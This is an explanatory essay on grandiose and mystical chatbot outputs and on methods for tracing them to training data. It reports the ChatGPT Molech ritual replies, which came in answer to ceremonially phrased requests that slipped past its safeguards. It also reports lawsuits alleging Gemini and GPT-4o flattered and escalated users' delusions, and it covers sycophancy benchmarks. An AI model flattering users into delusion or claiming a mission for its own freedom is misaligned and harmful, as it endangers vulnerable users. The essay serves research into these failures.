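# Tracing grandiose and initiation-themed model outputs back to their pretraining sources

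## Mystical and grandiose outputs, and what it means to find their source

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on large language models, which are programs that learn from a large quantity of text how to continue whatever text a person gives them. The continuation usually suits the question, but sometimes the model's replies move step by step towards mysticism, ritual or the idea that the user is a chosen one, although the user never clearly asked for any of that. This drift is called grandiose escalation. The trigger may be a cue word, which has both an ordinary use and an esoteric or fictional one, such as "gate", "initiation" or the name of an old god.

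A model learns its language from text, so one way to explain such a reply is to look for the text behind it. Training data attribution methods assign credit for an output to items in the training data. They rest on quite different ideas of what makes a text the source of a reply, and a case from July 2025 shows why that matters.

### The Molech conversations

The Atlantic's *ChatGPT Gave Instructions for Murder, Self-Mutilation, and Devil Worship* (2025) began with a tip from a man who had been watching a show that mentioned Molech, a Canaanite god whom tradition links to child sacrifice. He asked ChatGPT for a cultural explainer, prompted it for a ritual offering, and found the results alarming. The reporter, Lila Shroff, and two of her colleagues then had very similar conversations in separate chats, on free and paid versions of ChatGPT. One conversation opened simply with a statement of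 interest in learning more about Molech.

The replies soon went beyond encyclopedic information. One used hundreds of words to describe a "deep magic" experience titled "The Gate of the Devourer". Others gave the user a phrase to type in exchange for the next document, such as a "Furnace and Flame PDF". When a colleague remarked that this was more encouraging than a Google search, ChatGPT replied that Google gives information, but "this is initiation."

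The reporters did ask for some of this. Shroff requested help with an offering, so a ritual of some kind was a responsive answer. ChatGPT's exchange with a colleague of Shroff's is better evidence of escalation. The colleague asked a factual question, whether Molech has anything to do with the Christian Satan. ChatGPT answered yes, explained at length, and then offered to write a full ritual script combining this theology with the colleague's earlier requests. The safeguards also seem to have depended on the style and genre of a request. When Shroff made a dangerous request in plain words, ChatGPT pointed to a crisis hotline, but it complied with related requests phrased in ceremonial language.

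Shroff attributed the outputs to ChatGPT's training on much of the text that exists online, "presumably including" material of this kind, and to its habit of encouraging users, which kept the conversation going. Landymore's *ChatGPT Caught Encouraging Bloody Ritual for Molech, Demon of Child Sacrifice* gave a similar explanation, citing the model's vast training data and poor judgement about when to stop. Shroff also noted that a person who finds a page about Molech on Wikipedia or YouTube can judge it by the site it appears on, but a chatbot's reply lacks that context.

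WIRED then argued, more specifically, that the vocabulary came from Warhammer 40,000, a science-fantasy war game in which Molech is a planet. The game has been in print since 1987, and its publisher and fans have produced rulebooks, novels and online encyclopedias, the sort of text that large web crawls collect. In the novels, Molech hides a gate to a demonic realm, and characters in the game's world call one alien species the Great Devourer. A model trained on this text could plausibly shift from writing about the god Molech to using the game's vocabulary.

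Other possible sources also fit. Egyptian mythology also has a devourer of the dead. European writers have for centuries described Molech's idol as a kind of bronze furnace, which suits "Furnace and Flame" at least as well as a war game does. Several of the replies Shroff quotes talk about Satan, inner sovereignty and becoming one's own master, which is closer to modern Satanist writing than to fiction about space marines.

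### When the user becomes the chosen one

Conversations with a chatbot can escalate without a ritual. In March 2026 Joel Gavalas sued Google over the death of his son Jonathan, a 36-year-old Floridian who had used the company's chatbot, Gemini. Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* (2026) reports that Jonathan began with ordinary tasks such as help with his writing, and that the dangerous spiral took two months. The family alleges that Gemini presented itself as a sentient superintelligence in love with him, and Jonathan as the man "chosen to lead a war" for its freedom, a phrase quoted in ABA Journal's *Google's AI platform incited man’s death by suicide and ‘mass casualty' attempt*. He went on what he believed was a mission near Miami's airport, where, according to *Google Gemini was a deadly ‘AI wife’ for this 36-year-old* (O'Brien, 2026), he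 searched for a humanoid robot and planned to intercept a truck that never appeared.

The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, told Fortune (2026) that Google had built a system that keeps people engaged by telling them, for instance, that they are "the chosen one in a secret war". Google replied in *Our statement on the Gavalas lawsuit* that its models generally perform well in such conversations, and that Gemini had clarified that it was an AI and had many times referred Jonathan to a crisis hotline. The lawsuit's allegations come from one side, and the plaintiff chose which passages to quote. Still, the captive machine mind, hidden war and lone human ally are stock elements of science fiction, and Edelson himself spoke of a "science fiction-like world". He also told O'Brien that Jonathan had gone to Gemini partly to talk about video games, so some of the fiction may have come from the user.

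Eugene Torres, a Manhattan accountant, had used ChatGPT for spreadsheets and legal advice. In May 2025, he asked it about simulation theory, the idea that people live inside a computer-made copy of the world, according to *They asked an AI chatbot questions. The answers sent them spiraling* (2025), a New York Times report carried by The Star. ChatGPT told him that the world had failed to contain him and said, "You're waking up" (Longreads, 2025). According to eWeek's *Inside the AI Conversations Pushing People to the Brink*, it also told him that he was "one of the Breakers", souls whose task was to wake false systems from within. "Waking up" has an obvious precedent in *The Matrix*, the film that made simulation theory popular. "Breakers" has no such obvious precedent, and the model may have composed it, so a search for the source of a phrase can fail because no single source exists.

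On the day the Times story appeared, Gruber (2025) objected to its opening claim that ChatGPT had distorted Torres's sense of reality. He thought the reporting offered plenty of evidence that the chatbot fed Torres's delusions but none that it caused them. The case of Michael Lines makes this objection harder to dismiss because, by his own lawyers' account, Lines introduced the grandiose idea and GPT-4o encouraged it. In Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), they describe how his questions about scripture became more frequent and personal until, during a manic period, he told the model he believed he was the son of man. They say GPT-4o suggested that he might have a "divine calling", compared his doubts to those of Moses, and advised him to look for confirmation in how institutions reacted to him. Lines sued in July 2026, according to Ars Technica's *Man told ChatGPT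 he was feeling delusional. ChatGPT insisted he was Jesus* (2026).

In the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a judge coordinated twelve suits against OpenAI with varied facts. The plaintiffs' memorandum for the original eight blames the product's design: its persistent memory, its human-like mannerisms, its push for more turns of conversation, and its "heightened sycophancy", sycophancy being a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or affirm the user. The lawyers in these suits mostly do not look for a source text, as WIRED did, but the two explanations are compatible. The model's words could come from a game, while the assistant's behavior could explain the direction the conversations took.

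The drift can also happen without a susceptible user. According to Fortune's *The GPT Oracle* (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude 4 moved into mystical themes unprompted, which its engineers had neither trained it to do nor predicted. When this happens between two copies of a model talking freely, researchers call it the spiritual bliss attractor. It is much less clear how common any of this is in ordinary conversations. Tejeda y Moreno (2026), in *OpenAI’s Religion Report But No Breakdown for Pagan Requests*, notes that OpenAI counts more than 70 million requests about religion to ChatGPT each week, but we can't tell from that count what the replies were like.

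### How training turns text into a reply

A language model processes text as tokens, which are often common words or fragments of rarer ones. A program called a tokenizer splits the text into these tokens. It will typically keep "gate" whole and may break "Molech" into pieces. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. To write a reply, the software picks one token, appends it, and runs the computation again.

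Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The developer gathers a corpus of trillions of tokens and adjusts the model's parameters, which number in the billions, to reduce a quantity known as the loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

The symbol $x_t$ stands for the token at position $t$, and $\theta$ stands for all the model's parameters. The loss is large wherever the model gave a low probability to the token that came next. Each batch of documents changes the parameters a little, and these changes add up with no record of what each document contributed. Attribution is difficult mostly because there is no such record in which to look up the source of a reply.

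To predict text well, a model must learn register as well as fact. A text that opens like an encyclopedia entry, a ritual manual or a page of game lore usually continues in the same style. A base model, which has been pretrained but does not yet behave like an assistant, tends to match that style when it continues the text.

Post-training covers the later stages that turn it into one. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), people or other models write example prompts with good answers, and the developer trains the model to predict those answers, usually with the same kind of loss. Preference training works from comparisons instead. A rater, who may be a person or another model, sees two answers to one prompt and picks the better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer first fits a reward model, which gives every answer $a$ a score $r(a)$, so that

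$$P(\text{rater prefers } a \text{ to } b) = \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring answers more likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same comparisons to adjust the model without a separate reward model. Either way, if raters lean towards answers that agree with them, the model learns to agree.

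One sentence of a reply can therefore take its vocabulary from one stage of training and its offer of further help from another. "The Gate of the Devourer" sounds like it comes from pretraining. The offer of a printable PDF, which the user gets by typing a phrase, is unlikely to come from a grimoire and looks more like an assistant's habit of proposing the next task. Replies are also shaped by text outside the training data. The earlier turns of the conversation, the developer's hidden instructions and any saved notes about the user all reach the model as text to continue, so Lines's own messages could shape the answers he got.

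### Which corpora outsiders can read

Nobody outside OpenAI can search ChatGPT's pretraining corpus for Molech, because the company does not publish it. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the details of the dataset, citing competition and safety. Developers also have a copyright motive for withholding training text, since authors and publishers have sued several of them over it. Privacy is another motive, since web crawls pick up a great deal of personal information. Many developers who release a model's weights (its trained parameters) still do not release the corpus.

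OLMo is the best-known exception. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, released the first OLMo models in 2024 along with Dolma, a pretraining corpus of about three trillion tokens. Dolma combines web pages, computer code, scientific papers, Reddit posts, public-domain books and Wikipedia. The institute has continued to publish training data with later versions. A researcher who gets an odd reply from OLMo can search the text the model learned from, and one with enough computing power can retrain the model on a different selection of text.

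The training data for ChatGPT and Gemini is undisclosed, so the researcher has to use an open corpus such as Dolma as a proxy. Commercial developers also crawl the public web, so a phrase that is common in Dolma is very probably in OpenAI's data as well, and corpus search tools can find exact phrases quickly. A phrase's absence from Dolma is weaker evidence, because the phrase may still appear in text that OpenAI licensed or collected by other means. Proportions are even harder to infer, because every developer filters its corpus and chooses how heavily to weight each part. Searching Dolma might settle whether web corpora contain Warhammer lore, but it can't show how much of it ChatGPT was trained on.

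### Four things "source" can mean

A cluster is a group of training documents alike in topic, source or style, such as all the Warhammer lore in a corpus. Someone who calls a cluster the source of a reply might be making any of four claims, and evidence for one can leave the others unresolved.

The least demanding sense of finding a source is *resemblance*: the cluster contains text that looks like the reply. A reader can check this without access to the model, because it only requires comparing two pieces of writing. The Warhammer explanation is strongest here, since the planet's name, its gate and the Devourer are reasonably good matches. But resemblance is weak evidence until other sources are compared too. If occult manuals and fantasy novels use the same words at the same rate, the match does not single out the game. Warhammer and occult manuals also both draw on older stories about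 demons, so a reply can resemble both clusters even if the model learned mainly from one of them, or from those older stories.

*Marginal influence* is a claim about the model. It holds if giving the cluster slightly more weight in training would have made the reply more probable. Write $x$ for the conversation so far, $y$ for the reply, and $\theta(\varepsilon)$ for the parameters that training would have produced with a small extra weight $\varepsilon$ on the cluster. The claim is then

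$$\left.\frac{d}{d\varepsilon}\, \log p_{\theta(\varepsilon)}(y \mid x)\,\right|_{\varepsilon = 0} > 0$$

Influence functions estimate this slope without retraining. A document can influence a reply it doesn't resemble. Customer-service transcripts, for example, might make "Would you like a printable PDF version" more likely than any amount of lore would. For Warhammer the slope is probably positive, since extra text about a place named Molech should make gates and devourers a bit more likely after that name. But thousands of other documents would also have a positive slope, so it is more useful to know how Warhammer's influence compares with theirs. Measuring that requires the model's parameters and training text, and outsiders have neither for ChatGPT.

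The cluster is *necessary* if the behaviour would be absent without it. The direct test is data ablation, which means retraining the model without those documents and seeing what changes. The result depends heavily on how the behaviour is defined. A model trained without any Warhammer text might well never produce the title "The Gate of the Devourer" but still turn a question about an old god into a rite with a different title. Losing the title would show that WIRED was right about the vocabulary. The game would be necessary for the escalation only if the rite disappeared too, which seems unlikely because so much other text on the web treats Molech in a ceremonial tone.

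Ablation can also mislead, because removing one source may have little effect when another can produce the same behaviour. In an invented example, a model escalates in 30 of 100 test conversations about Molech. The developer removes the game lore, retrains, and gets 28. Restoring the lore and removing the occult manuals gives 27, and removing both gives 2. Neither cluster is necessary, because each can substitute for the other, but having at least one of them nearly is. A researcher who ran only the first experiment would wrongly conclude that the game lore played no part.

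A cluster is *sufficient* if adding it to a training set that did not produce the behaviour makes the behaviour appear. The result depends on the rest of the training. A base model trained on a lot of Warhammer text might answer a question about Molech by describing a planet, in the flat tone of a fan encyclopedia, and never address the reader as an initiate. If the same lore produced initiations only after preference training, it would be sufficient only for a model trained to be an eager assistant. The suggestion that ChatGPT took its vocabulary from Warhammer is compatible with this possibility. Researchers could test for sufficiency by taking a version of OLMo, an open model, that answers questions about Molech soberly, training it further on the game's novels and rulebooks, and asking the questions again.

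## How an ambiguous word can start an escalation, and how escalation is measured

To test whether Warhammer text is sufficient for grandiose escalation, a researcher needs a way to score escalation. It also helps to know how a single word could start it. Pretraining suggests a mechanism, though one that fits base models better than assistants.

### Guessing the kind of document

Nobody labels the pretraining text by genre, so a model that predicts it well has to pick up the register from the words themselves. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives an idealised description of this:

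$$P(\text{register} \mid \text{cue}) \propto P(\text{cue} \mid \text{register}) \, P(\text{register})$$

The last factor is the prior, which is how probable the register was before the cue appeared. The factor before it is the likelihood, which is how often the cue turns up in text of that register. The probability of the next word $w$ after the context $c$ is then an average over the registers $r$, weighted by how probable each one now is:

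$$p(w \mid c) = \sum_r p(w \mid r, c)\, P(r \mid c)$$

An invented example shows how fast the probabilities can shift. Suppose a question about ancient religion has a prior probability of 0.90 of leading into reference text, 0.08 of leading into game lore and 0.02 of leading into a ritual manual. Compared with reference text, a cue word in the question is 20 times as likely in game lore and 10 times as likely in a ritual manual. Then a second cue arrives that is 10 times as likely in either of them as in reference text.

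| Register | Prior | Relative likelihood of first cue | After first cue | Relative likelihood of second cue | After both cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference text | 0.90 | 1 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Game lore | 0.08 | 20 | 0.59 | 10 | 0.85 |
| Ritual manual | 0.02 | 10 | 0.07 | 10 | 0.11 |

Each value in the "after first cue" column is the prior times its likelihood (0.90, 1.60 and 0.20), divided by the sum of those products, 2.70. One word has made game lore the most probable register. The second cue is equally likely in lore and ritual, so the ratio between them stays at 8 to 1 while both become more probable and reference text becomes less so. If the user then asks for an offering, and such a request is 30 times as likely in a ritual manual as in the other two registers, the probability of the ritual manual rises to 0.78. A conversation could reach ritual through game lore even if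 no single message looked like a request for it.

Multiplying the likelihoods like this assumes that the cues are independent within each register, but they often aren't. Warhammer text that has mentioned "Molech" is more likely than usual to mention "gate", so the true shift towards game lore would be larger than the one in the table.

This describes a base model fairly well but an assistant less well. An assistant receives its input in a chat format that is rare on the web, and its developer has trained it to follow that format with a helpful answer, so we can no longer infer how likely it is to write game lore from the share of game lore in the corpus. After preference training, the model's probabilities also no longer estimate how often a text occurs. The formula also treats registers as mutually exclusive, with probabilities that sum to 1, but an assistant can blend them, as ChatGPT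 did when it offered a Molech ritual as a PDF.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) takes post-training into account. It proposes that a model learns to simulate many different characters in pretraining, and that post-training elicits and refines one of them, the Assistant. If so, a cue word might change which other characters the Assistant resembles, so that it takes on some traits of a priest or a game master while keeping its helpful manner. This seems to fit the Molech conversations better, but it is much harder to measure.

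### How a conversation feeds itself

Everything written so far in a conversation is context for the next reply. If the model's first answer mentions a devourer, that word is a cue for its second answer, just as if the user had typed it. The user will probably then ask what the devourer wants, which adds another cue.

It's tempting to conclude that a model left to itself will slide ever further into the esoteric. For an ideal predictor this is wrong. Averaged over the words it might write next, the probability of a register after the next word equals the probability before it:

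$$\sum_w p(w \mid c)\, P(r \mid c, w) = P(r \mid c)$$

After the first cue in the example, the ritual manual has a probability of 0.07. If the model keeps writing without further input, its own words will settle the register, but only about 7 in 100 continuations will settle on ritual. The model's own words can therefore fix the register of a single conversation without making ritual more common across many conversations. A steady drift in one direction needs another cause. Possible causes include post-training that favours vivid or flattering replies, a sampling setting that favours the likeliest words, and a user whose replies lean one way.

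There is some evidence that an assistant's reading of its user drifts during a conversation. *Spiral-Bench*, a test described below, puts models through 20-turn conversations with a simulated, suggestible user. *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026) describes a variant in which the models also had to state their assumptions about the user at each turn. In every model, the assumption that the user was looking for emotional support and belonging grew steadily over the conversation. This is evidence about sycophancy rather than register, and some of the drift may accurately reflect changes in the simulated user.

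*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) formally models the user's side of the loop. The user is perfectly rational and starts with a 50% belief in one yes-or-no fact. In each round, she states an opinion, drawn at random in proportion to her current belief. The bot looks at two pieces of evidence, each of which points to the truth with probability 3/5, and tells her about one of them. An impartial bot picks one at random and reports it honestly. A sycophantic bot says whatever will most strengthen the opinion she has just stated, whether or not it is true. Each reply is sycophantic with probability $\pi$, which the user believes is zero.

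The simulation ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds each for every value of $\pi$. Chandra and colleagues counted a catastrophic spiral whenever the user became at least 99% confident of the false answer. This almost never happened with an impartial bot. The rate was significantly higher at $\pi = 0.1$ and reached one half at $\pi = 1$, where the user ends up certain of whichever answer she voiced first. As a control, they replaced the sycophantic replies with random ones. Random falsehoods also caused spirals, but fewer at every value of $\pi$ above zero, because they did not depend on her opinion.

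More surprisingly, a sycophantic bot that says only true things also caused more spirals as $\pi$ rose, though fewer than one that could lie. Suppose the bot is always sycophantic and the user has just voiced the false answer. The bot can support her without lying unless both pieces of evidence point to the truth, which happens with probability 9/25. So it supports the false answer 64% of the time, compared with 40% for an impartial bot. When she voices the true answer, it supports the false one only 16% of the time. Once her belief in the false answer passes about 71%, the bot's replies push her, on average, further from the truth. She can get there from 50% if misleading replies outnumber truthful ones by three near the start.

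Spirals were much less common when the user knew that the bot might be sycophantic and tried to estimate $\pi$ as she went. At high values of $\pi$, she quickly recognized the sycophancy. When $\pi$ was between 0.1 and 0.5, she was still at significantly more risk than with an impartial bot.

This model represents only a belief about one fact, not text, so it can't be used to trace where ritual language comes from. It also starts the user at even odds, which is high for a claim like "I am the chosen one". A higher prior for the truth lowers the rates, although Chandra and colleagues found the same pattern between conditions. The model does establish that agreement plus a user who reacts to it is enough to produce a spiral, wherever the vocabulary comes from.

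### When two copies of a model talk

The spiritual bliss attractor was observed in conversations without a human user. Anthropic first reported it in the May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a document on the model's testing. Anthropic connected two copies of the model with minimal instructions such as "You have complete freedom". In 90–100% of these conversations, the copies soon turned to consciousness and their own existence. By 30 turns, most had moved on to themes of cosmic unity or collective consciousness, often with Sanskrit, emoji or blank space. Across 200 conversations of 30 turns each, the word "consciousness" appeared about 96 times per transcript, "eternal" appeared in all but one transcript, and one transcript contained 2,725 spiral emoji.

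The model entered the state even in automated audits that gave it specific tasks or roles, some of them harmful. It did so within 50 turns in about 13% of interactions. When Anthropic let the two copies end their conversation, they stopped after about seven turns, having discussed consciousness and thanked each other without going on to the spiritual part. Anthropic had not trained the model for any of this on purpose, but any accidental cause remains possible, including side effects of training it to be warm and curious.

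Claude almost never mentioned supernatural entities, and its themes were closer to Buddhism and other Eastern traditions than to Molech. If this kind of loop amplifies a model's existing leanings, different models' conversations should end differently, and they do. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had models debate 20 controversial social and policy topics for 20 turns, with themselves and with each other. Each model's debates with itself ended in a characteristic style, whatever the topic. In mixed pairs, Claude Haiku drew its partners towards its own habits, such as commenting on the conversation itself, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. Because these were policy debates, they are evidence about drift in general rather than about the bliss state. Ko and Geiping mention an earlier explanation of the bliss state, in which each copy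 sends back a slightly intensified version of its partner's positive tendencies and the effect compounds.

Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) ran the broadest test of the attractor so far in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*. They had each of seven models talk to itself for 60 messages, 30 per speaker, starting from "Hello!". Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the seven, then read each transcript and assigned it to one of six phases: ordinary exchange, reflection on the conversation, philosophy of consciousness, gratitude, spiritual convergence, and finally a compressed language of symbols and silence. They counted the last two as spiritual bliss. Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached those two phases within the first half of the dialogue and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly remained in the earlier phases.

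Some dialogues fell into a loop without reaching the attractor, and the loop didn't always involve mystical content. In one, two copies of Grok discussed an imaginary lawsuit about a flood and were still following its appeals at the end. In another, which did have a mystical theme, two copies of GPT-4.1 nano wrote a myth about a "First Weaver" and then explained to each other how to lay it out as a PDF.

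Lopez-Sola and colleagues suggest that the attractor reflects the dynamics of dialogue itself, not a particular model or prompt. That seems too strong, since three of the seven models didn't settle there. Their instructions may also have contributed, because they invited each model to follow any direction "that calls to you" and to pursue "whatever emerges naturally", which already sounds a bit spiritual. The opening message also mattered a great deal on DeepSeek V4 Flash. All five dialogues that began with "Hello!" reached bliss, but none of the three that began with an arithmetic problem did, under the same instructions. Three is a small number, but the weights were identical, so a difference in training data can't explain the result.

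That comparison within one model is valuable because comparisons between models have a serious confound. Lopez-Sola and colleagues also sent the models harmful requests with a finished dialogue still in the context, and the share of safe answers rose more after dialogues that had reached bliss. But those dialogues came mostly from Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek, while the others came mainly from GPT-4.1 nano and Grok. They acknowledge that differences between the models, rather than the bliss state, may explain the gain. On DeepSeek, a dialogue about arithmetic also made harmful answers less common. An attribution study that compared the training text behind the mystical dialogues with the text behind the rest would have the same problem, because it would largely be comparing Google's corpus with xAI's.

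### Tests with simulated users

Researchers simulate credulous users to test how a model responds to them. The best-known test is Spiral-Bench, which the AI researcher Sam Paech released in August 2025. According to The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking*, it runs 30 conversations of 20 turns each, in which the open model Kimi K2 plays a trusting "seeker". GPT-5 grades every reply on nine criteria, including escalation, sycophancy, delusion reinforcement, claims of consciousness and pushback. The article reports safety scores at launch of more than 86 points for GPT-5 and o3 and 22.4 for DeepSeek-R1-0528, all of which are now old models.

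Psychosis-bench, described in *The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues, 2025), uses a script instead. A clinician wrote 16 scenarios of 12 turns each, in which a user moves from loneliness or curiosity to a fixed delusion and then acts on it. GPT-4o-mini scores each reply from 0, for challenging the delusion, to 2, for validating or elaborating it. The eight models tested averaged 0.91, from 0.26 for Claude Sonnet 4 to 1.34 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with GPT-5 at 0.42. Models scored worst on grandiose and messianic delusions, averaging 1.13, compared with 0.74 for romantic delusions and 0.66 for delusions about hidden messages.

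The scenarios come in pairs that share their first three turns. After that, one version states the delusion openly and the other hides it behind plausible requests. Models confirmed the delusion significantly more often when it was hidden. This fits the Molech conversations, where users got answers with ceremonial wording that they did not get with plain wording.

A more recent simulation by researchers at City University of New York and King's College London showed similar differences between models. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety*, Grok and Gemini encouraged the user's delusions, while Claude and a newer ChatGPT model held back.

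Rankings like these can change with how and when the models are tested. *AI Induced Psychosis* (2025) reports that Claude 4 Sonnet did badly on Spiral-Bench but quite well with a different set of simulated users, so a score depends partly on which simulated user the model talks to. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, repeated 14 of the Spiral-Bench conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-5, both through the API, the programming interface that most researchers use, and by pasting messages into the ChatGPT website by hand. GPT-4o behaved nearly twice as badly through the API as on the website. In GPT-5's API results, bad behaviours outnumbered good ones about ten to one in August, but by October the good outnumbered the bad by a similar margin, even though the model name was the same.

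Averages also hid how the models' behavior changed during a conversation. On the website, GPT-4o and GPT-5 referred the user to outside help about equally often, but GPT-4o did so mostly near the start, while GPT-5 did so more as the delusion grew. A study of escalation needs this information, which a single score per conversation omits.

A more basic problem for attribution is that the simulated user usually does the escalating in these tests, so they measure how readily a model goes along. A low score on psychosis-bench is therefore weak evidence about whether a model would escalate when the user doesn't.

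### A measurement that attribution can use

Attribution methods need a definite quantity to explain, and "the model went mystical" isn't one. A better quantity comes from matched prompts. The researcher writes a question with an ambiguous cue word and copies it with a neutral word in that place. She also writes two replies that suit both questions, with the same facts and about the same length, one in mystical language and one plain. If $x_{\text{cue}}$ and $x_{\text{neutral}}$ are the two prompts, and $y_{\text{myst}}$ and $y_{\text{plain}}$ the two replies, the effect of the cue word is

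$$D = \log \frac{p(y_{\text{myst}} \mid x_{\text{cue}})}{p(y_{\text{plain}} \mid x_{\text{cue}})} - \log \frac{p(y_{\text{myst}} \mid x_{\text{neutral}})}{p(y_{\text{plain}} \mid x_{\text{neutral}})}$$

Each ratio measures how much the model favours the mystical reply after one of the prompts. Subtracting removes effects unrelated to the cue, such as a reply using common words. In the invented example, if the mystical reply could only come from game lore and the plain one only from reference text, a neutral word equally common in both would give $D = \log 20$, or about 3. So $D$ roughly measures how far the word shifts the model's prediction of register. Without the subtraction, an attribution method might just return the documents that make mystical prose more likely whatever the prompt.

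Neutral words are hard to find. Chemosh, a Moabite god who would otherwise be a good match for Molech, shares his name with a god in the *Dragonlance* fantasy novels. Yarikh, the Canaanite moon god, has fewer other associations but is much more obscure, so a model may answer briefly just because it knows little about him. It is sensible to use several neutral words for each cue and several pairs of replies, and to check that the result doesn't depend on any one of them.

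Computing $D$ requires the probabilities of whole replies, which an open model such as OLMo provides. It also relies on replies that a person wrote, and the model might never produce anything like them. So the researcher should also sample real conversations, and she needs many because escalation may be rare. If it happened in 5% of conversations with the cue word and 1% with the neutral one, she would need roughly 300 conversations per word for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Turns within a conversation depend on each other, so 20 turns don't count as 20 independent observations.

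Each turn needs its own score. A scale might give 0 to a plain answer, 1 to esoteric language about the subject, 2 to a reply that treats the user as a participant, and 3 to one that gives the user a special status or mission. The researcher should also record whether the user or the model used each esoteric term first. In one set of conversations, the user's side can be a fixed script of bland replies such as "Please go on", so that any drift comes from the model. In another, the researcher can replace the model's first mystical reply with a plain version and let the conversation continue. If the escalation stops, the model's own words were sustaining it. If it comes back, the cue word or something else in the prompt is enough to cause it.

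With this many replies, a model has to do most of the scoring, and people have to check it. The two research assistants who graded each conversation for Kirgis and colleagues agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.41 on individual behaviours and 0.52 on overall good and bad behaviour. GPT-5 agreed with each of them better than they agreed with each other. One person's grades are therefore too noisy to check a model judge against, and the judge needs to be compared with the average of several people's grades. Stanford's *DelusionEval*, a set of 725 labelled conversation excerpts, could serve as a first check, although its labels concern delusional spirals in general. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* describes a more thorough process. Experts rate the scenarios, the simulated conversations and the judge's verdicts, and the judge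 scores the same material repeatedly to show how much its verdicts vary.

Experimenters should blank out the cue word and its neutral partner in replies to matched prompts before the judge and the human raters read them. Otherwise, the judge may label a reply mystical just because it contains the name "Molech", which would create the very difference the experiment is meant to detect.

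## Searching the training text for matching passages

A researcher who has sampled mystical replies from an open model can start looking for their source by searching the model's training text. She first has to decide what counts as similar text. A search can look for the same words in the same order, for the same unusual words in any order, or for a similar meaning, and each brings back different documents. Take an invented sentence from a reply about Molech:

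> In the name of all that is holy, kneel before Molech, for the ember has already chosen you.

The search results described for it below are invented too, but they are typical.

### Exact matches

Reading trillions of tokens for every query would be too slow, so exact search needs an index. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min et al., 2024) uses a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus, sorted in dictionary order by its suffix, the text from that position to the end of the corpus. All occurrences of "in the name of all that is holy" are therefore next to each other in the list. The program finds the first and last of them by repeatedly halving the list, which takes about 40 steps for a few trillion tokens. Their positions in the list give the number of matches, and each entry leads to the document containing that match.

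The index takes 7 bytes per token. One 128-core machine built the index for RedPajama, an open corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, in about two days. Counting a phrase's occurrences then took less than 20 milliseconds on average, however long or common the phrase was.

OLMoTrace applies this kind of index to a whole reply from one of the OLMo models. As Liu, Blanton and colleagues describe in *OLMoTrace* (2025), it first finds the spans of the reply that appear word for word in the training data. A span can't run past a full stop or a line break, can't begin or end in the middle of a word, and counts only if no longer match contains it. OLMoTrace then ranks the spans by their unigram probability, which is the product of the frequencies $p(t)$ of their tokens in the training data:

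$$P(\text{span}) = \prod_{t \in \text{span}} p(t)$$

It keeps the spans with the lowest values, one for every 20 tokens of the reply. For each span, it retrieves up to ten documents, choosing at random if there are more than ten. It then merges overlapping spans and sorts the documents by relevance.

The product is meant to favour spans that are long and contain unusual words. When Liu and colleagues ranked spans by this measure instead of by length, the share of first-listed documents that GPT-4o judged relevant rose from 57% to 64%. But length still counts for a lot. "In the name of all that is holy" has eight words, and if each makes up about 1 in 250 words of the corpus, their product is about $10^{-19}$. A match of three much rarer words, at 1 in 100,000 each, has a larger product, $10^{-15}$, and so ranks lower. OLMoTrace would therefore highlight the oath, and the ten documents might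 include historical novels and everyday complaints.

Willison (2025) reports a similar result in *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM*. He asked Olmo 3 for a conference biography of himself, and OLMoTrace matched phrases such as "is a software engineer and entrepreneur based in" to documents that had nothing to do with him. The model's reasoning before the biography also included the false statement that he works at Anthropic, and the documents did not help explain why.

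For OLMo 2 32B Instruct, OLMoTrace searches the full training data of 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. It takes 4.46 seconds on average for a reply of 458 tokens. Only 1.6 billion of the training tokens come from post-training, but a stock offer to write the next document may well come from a fine-tuning example among them.

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) launched the tool in April 2025. According to Ai2, it initially covered OLMo 2 32B Instruct, OLMo 2 13B Instruct and the smaller OLMoE, and was extended to Olmo 3 that November. Ai2 promised "full traceability back to training data" for the model family in its *Olmo 3* announcement. However, infini-gram's *API Endpoint* page lists public indexes for the three earlier models but not for Olmo 3. Researchers who want to run their own queries on Olmo 3's pretraining mix of 5.9 trillion tokens may therefore have to build an index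 of about 41 terabytes.

### Ranking by shared words

Exact search gave no special weight to "Molech", the word a human reader would notice first. BM25, a ranking formula that Stephen Robertson and his colleagues developed for search engines in the 1990s, gives that word the most weight. It takes a query of any length, ignores the order of the words, and returns a ranked list of documents. The score of a document $D$ for a query $Q$ is

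$$\text{score}(D, Q) = \sum_{q \in Q} \text{IDF}(q)\, \frac{f(q, D)\,(k_1 + 1)}{f(q, D) + k_1\left(1 - b + b\,\frac{|D|}{\text{avgdl}}\right)}$$

$$\text{IDF}(q) = \ln\left(\frac{N - n(q) + 0.5}{n(q) + 0.5} + 1\right)$$

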